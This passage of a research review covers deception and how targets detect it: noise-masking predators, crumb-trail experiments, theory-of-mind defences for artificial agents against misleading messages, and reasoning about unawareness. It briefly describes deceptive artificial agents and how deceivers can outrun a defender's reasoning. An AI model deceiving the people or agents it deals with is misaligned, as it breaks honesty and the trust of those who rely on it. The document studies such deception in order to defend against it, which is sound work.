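In one example, a predator adds just enough noise for a single silence to reassure the prey. Suppose natural noise occurs half the time, the prey initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a predator, and she relaxes completely once her estimate falls to 20 per cent.

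| Noises in a row so far | Prey's probability of a predator | Chance that the predator steps if nature is silent | Chance of another noise if the predator is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 1 | 64% | 86% | 93% |
| 2 | 76% | 92% | 96% |
| 3 | 86% | 96% | 98% |

The chance of another noise is always 50 per cent in a safe forest, but with this predator it rises as the streak of noises gets longer. The prey expects so much noise from a predator that one silence always cuts the probability she gives to a predator being there to 20 per cent.

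Noor and Payró argue that a silence is bound to come, after which the predator moves only under natural noise and the prey stays relaxed for good. With the numbers above, however, the predator adds noise so reliably as the streak grows that there is a 75 per cent chance a silence never comes, in which case the prey's suspicion approaches certainty. No predator could be sure of calming her, because her suspicion has to average out to the 50 per cent she started with.

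The result for the more watchful prey, who becomes vigilant at random, doesn't depend on this argument. A predator facing her must either add no noise or add it at a varying rate. If the predator added noise at a steady rate, a long enough silence would convince her that she was alone, and she would no longer become vigilant after the usual number of noises.

A shallow target could look for such patterns without understanding the predator. In a safe forest, the chance of five noises in a row is 3 per cent, so a prey who knows the normal noise level has reason to worry if she hears them. This resembles the compression check in the bargaining game. Noor and Payró suggest that even the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a streak is due to end, could help, because a prey who expects short streaks will react sooner to a long one, though she will also have more false alarms.

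Concealment can leave other traces. When the luxury group LVMH tried to take over Hermès, it bought shares 4.9 per cent at a time because French law required it to disclose holdings above 5 per cent. According to Noor and Payró, the attempt failed because Hermès noticed how little of its stock was trading.

### Crumbs on the kitchen floor

Traces are harder to interpret when the deceiver has chosen where to leave them. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues tested this with floor plans of shared apartments. In the first experiment, 100 people drew a character's route to the fridge for a snack and back to their room. Half were fetching a snack, while the others were stealing a roommate's and knew that the character would drop crumbs somewhere on the way back.

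The thieves took routes back that were about two squares longer on average, and they tended to wander around the kitchen so that the crumbs might fall somewhere less incriminating. Their routes to the fridge, which left no crumbs, were about as long as those of people with nothing to hide. This fits a model of a depth-2 thief, who considers what a detective will conclude from the crumbs.

In the second experiment, another 100 people saw where the crumbs had fallen and judged which of two characters had taken the snack. Half were told that the culprit was a thief trying to avoid leaving incriminating evidence. A detective would have to reason at depth 3 to use this information fully, working out how a thief would choose a route to mislead a detective at depth 1.

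The warned detectives mainly became less certain. On a scale that ran 50 points in each direction from "uncertain", their answers were about 10 points closer to the middle. A simple formula based on each character's distance from the fridge and from the crumbs predicted their answers better than the model of nested reasoning did. Teo and colleagues conclude that people plan deception well but may struggle to reason about other people's deception.

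A detective who becomes less certain is partly ignoring the evidence. This makes the detective less likely to blame an innocent roommate, but it also helps the thief escape. The detectives had no money at stake in being right, and Teo and colleagues suggest that higher stakes might lead to more careful reasoning.

*A ToM Inspired Agenda for AI Safety Research* offers the more hopeful conjecture that defenders may have an advantage, because recognising hostile intent requires spotting a pattern, whereas a deceiver has to keep adapting the deception. The snack experiments count somewhat against this, since the thieves seemed to find their task easier than the detectives did. But the thieves had to mislead someone only once, and a deceiver who had to keep it up for weeks would leave much more evidence.

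### Using theory of mind as a defence

An alternative is to give the target a better model of the deceiver. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) proposes using theory of mind to defend artificial agents in a shared environment against misleading messages. The defence operates after training, while the agents are acting.

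In other work, Piazza and colleagues examine the limits of such defences. As Alon and colleagues summarise it, deceivers thrive when other agents play in a fixed way, learn with a bias or act irrationally. A defence that predicts what a rational agent would do can fail in all these cases. Piazza and colleagues also assume that the target can infer the deceiver's intention, within limits. That assumption fails if the deceiver reasons more deeply than the target can represent.

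The target could add another step of reasoning, but the deceiver could then do the same. Extra depth can also lead to mistakes even when nobody responds to it, as when the depth-3 receiver misjudged the simplest bargainer.

Researchers have mostly tested these defences in different games against different deceivers, so it is hard to say which is best. In *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Piazza (2026) finds that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for analysing deceptive agents, and sets out to build one.

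### Believing that there are things one has not thought of

The defences so far assume that the target knows what kind of game she is playing. To guard against something like the hole in the casino ceiling, she would first have to suspect that she has overlooked a possibility. This suspicion is surprisingly hard to describe in formal logic.

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, model a player who knows only part of a game. She believes a statement if it is true in every course of play she considers possible. They add phrases such as "there is a statement that..." to the language so that it can express her doubts about her own awareness. One can then write "there is a statement of which Alice is unaware", which may well be true.

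Yet Alice can never believe it. The courses of play she considers possible contain only things she has thought of, so in all of them she is aware of everything there is. If B stands for "Alice believes" and A for "Alice is aware of", then

B(for every statement q, A(q))

holds at every point where she has to decide. The richer language can state the doubt, but she remains certain that it is unfounded. She has no such difficulty with other people, and can easily believe that Bob has overlooked something.

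Grant and Quiggin's solution is to let a player reason from experience as well as by deduction. She remembers discovering possibilities she had previously missed. She also sees that other players overlook things, and has no reason to think she is an exception. Neither observation proves that she is missing something now, but each gives her reason to act as if she might be.

The negative result depends on how one models unawareness. Grant and Quiggin note that it doesn't hold in models that separate what a person has explicitly in mind from what she knows only implicitly. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo used a model of this kind. In Walker's approach, the person first forms a conjecture about whether she is fully aware, perhaps from experience, and then reasons in the ordinary way about everything else. Walker showed that this approach can have a consistent logic, so conjecturing about one's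 own awareness isn't paradoxical.

### Acting on the suspicion

Alice may know that she could have missed something, but she doesn't know what it is, so she needs a rule that doesn't depend on knowing. Grant and Quiggin return to the buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit and the owner who has never thought of an innovation. Each could refuse to trade whenever experience suggests that the other may know of something that would make the deal a loss. If either follows this rule, there is no trade.

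Suppose the lawsuit has a 30 per cent chance and would lower the value of a share by $20, while the innovation has a 10 per cent chance and would raise it by $20. The buyer considers only the innovation, so she expects to gain $2 a share, but on average she would lose $4. The rule protects her from that loss, but it also costs the owner an average gain of $4. If the two chances were swapped, it would protect him at her expense. Neither can tell who has the worse blind spot, so the rule is better suited to people who want to avoid losses than to those who want the highest average return.

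Refusing everything would also rule out deals that benefit both sides. Grant and Quiggin say that the argument against trading applies when there is nothing to gain overall, as in this example. They also accept that experience can support confidence. If Alice has always noticed surprises at least five moves before they mattered, she may reasonably trust her view of a game that will end in three moves. A deceiver could exploit this by making an unusual situation look simple and familiar.

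The buyer of the flooded car can also ask for a guarantee against any defect, without naming one. The seller of a dry car can agree at little cost, but the seller of a damaged one would have to refuse or pay her back. She could notice a refusal, so the unravelling argument would work again. She would need a way to discover the damage later, and a court or the seller's reputation to enforce the guarantee.

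Other people may also have thought of what she has missed. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) presents an auction in which a mediator collects everyone's knowledge. In the paper's example, two contractors bid for a three-part project, though each has thought of only two of the parts.

| Part | First contractor's cost | Second contractor's cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | Not considered |
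| B | 41 | 38 |
| C | Not considered | 29 |
| Opening bid | 64 | 67 |

The mediator tells both contractors about all three parts and asks them to complete their bids without changing the figures they have already given. The first contractor adds 16 for part C, which brings its bid to 80. If the second adds 10 for part A, its bid is 77, which makes it the cheaper choice. The process repeats until nobody has anything to add. Pram and Schipper show that suitable payments give participants a reason to report truthfully, and that the organiser doesn't need to know all the parts beforehand.

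This makes it harder for one contractor to profit from what the buyer hasn't considered. But it can reveal only what at least one participant has thought of and has a reason to mention, so it wouldn't have helped a poker player when only the cheats at the table knew about the ceiling.

### What the target needs to know

None of these defences, apart from theory of mind, requires the target to follow the deceiver's reasoning. They replace that requirement with others.

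| Defence | What the target needs to know | When it fails or costs most |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and refusal | How honest partners behave and what she should earn from them | Honest behaviour varies widely, or she can't afford to walk away |
| Minimax | The payoffs and every available move | The deceiver is hiding the payoffs |
| Ignoring messages | What to do without them, and which signals are messages | Most messages are honest and useful |
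| Acting at random | How often to choose each action | Random choices waste good opportunities |
| Looking for traces | What the situation normally looks like | The deceiver imitates it exactly |
| Theory of mind | What kinds of deceiver exist and how they reason | The deceiver is deeper than she can represent |
| Caution about unknowns | That people in her position are often surprised | Most offers are as good as they look |

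Much of this knowledge comes from experience, so targets who face the same situation many times have an advantage. A person who meets a fraudster once has no series of offers to check and no record of what she should have earned. She has to rely on rules she chose beforehand, such as refusing any deal without a guarantee, or on someone who has seen the trick before.
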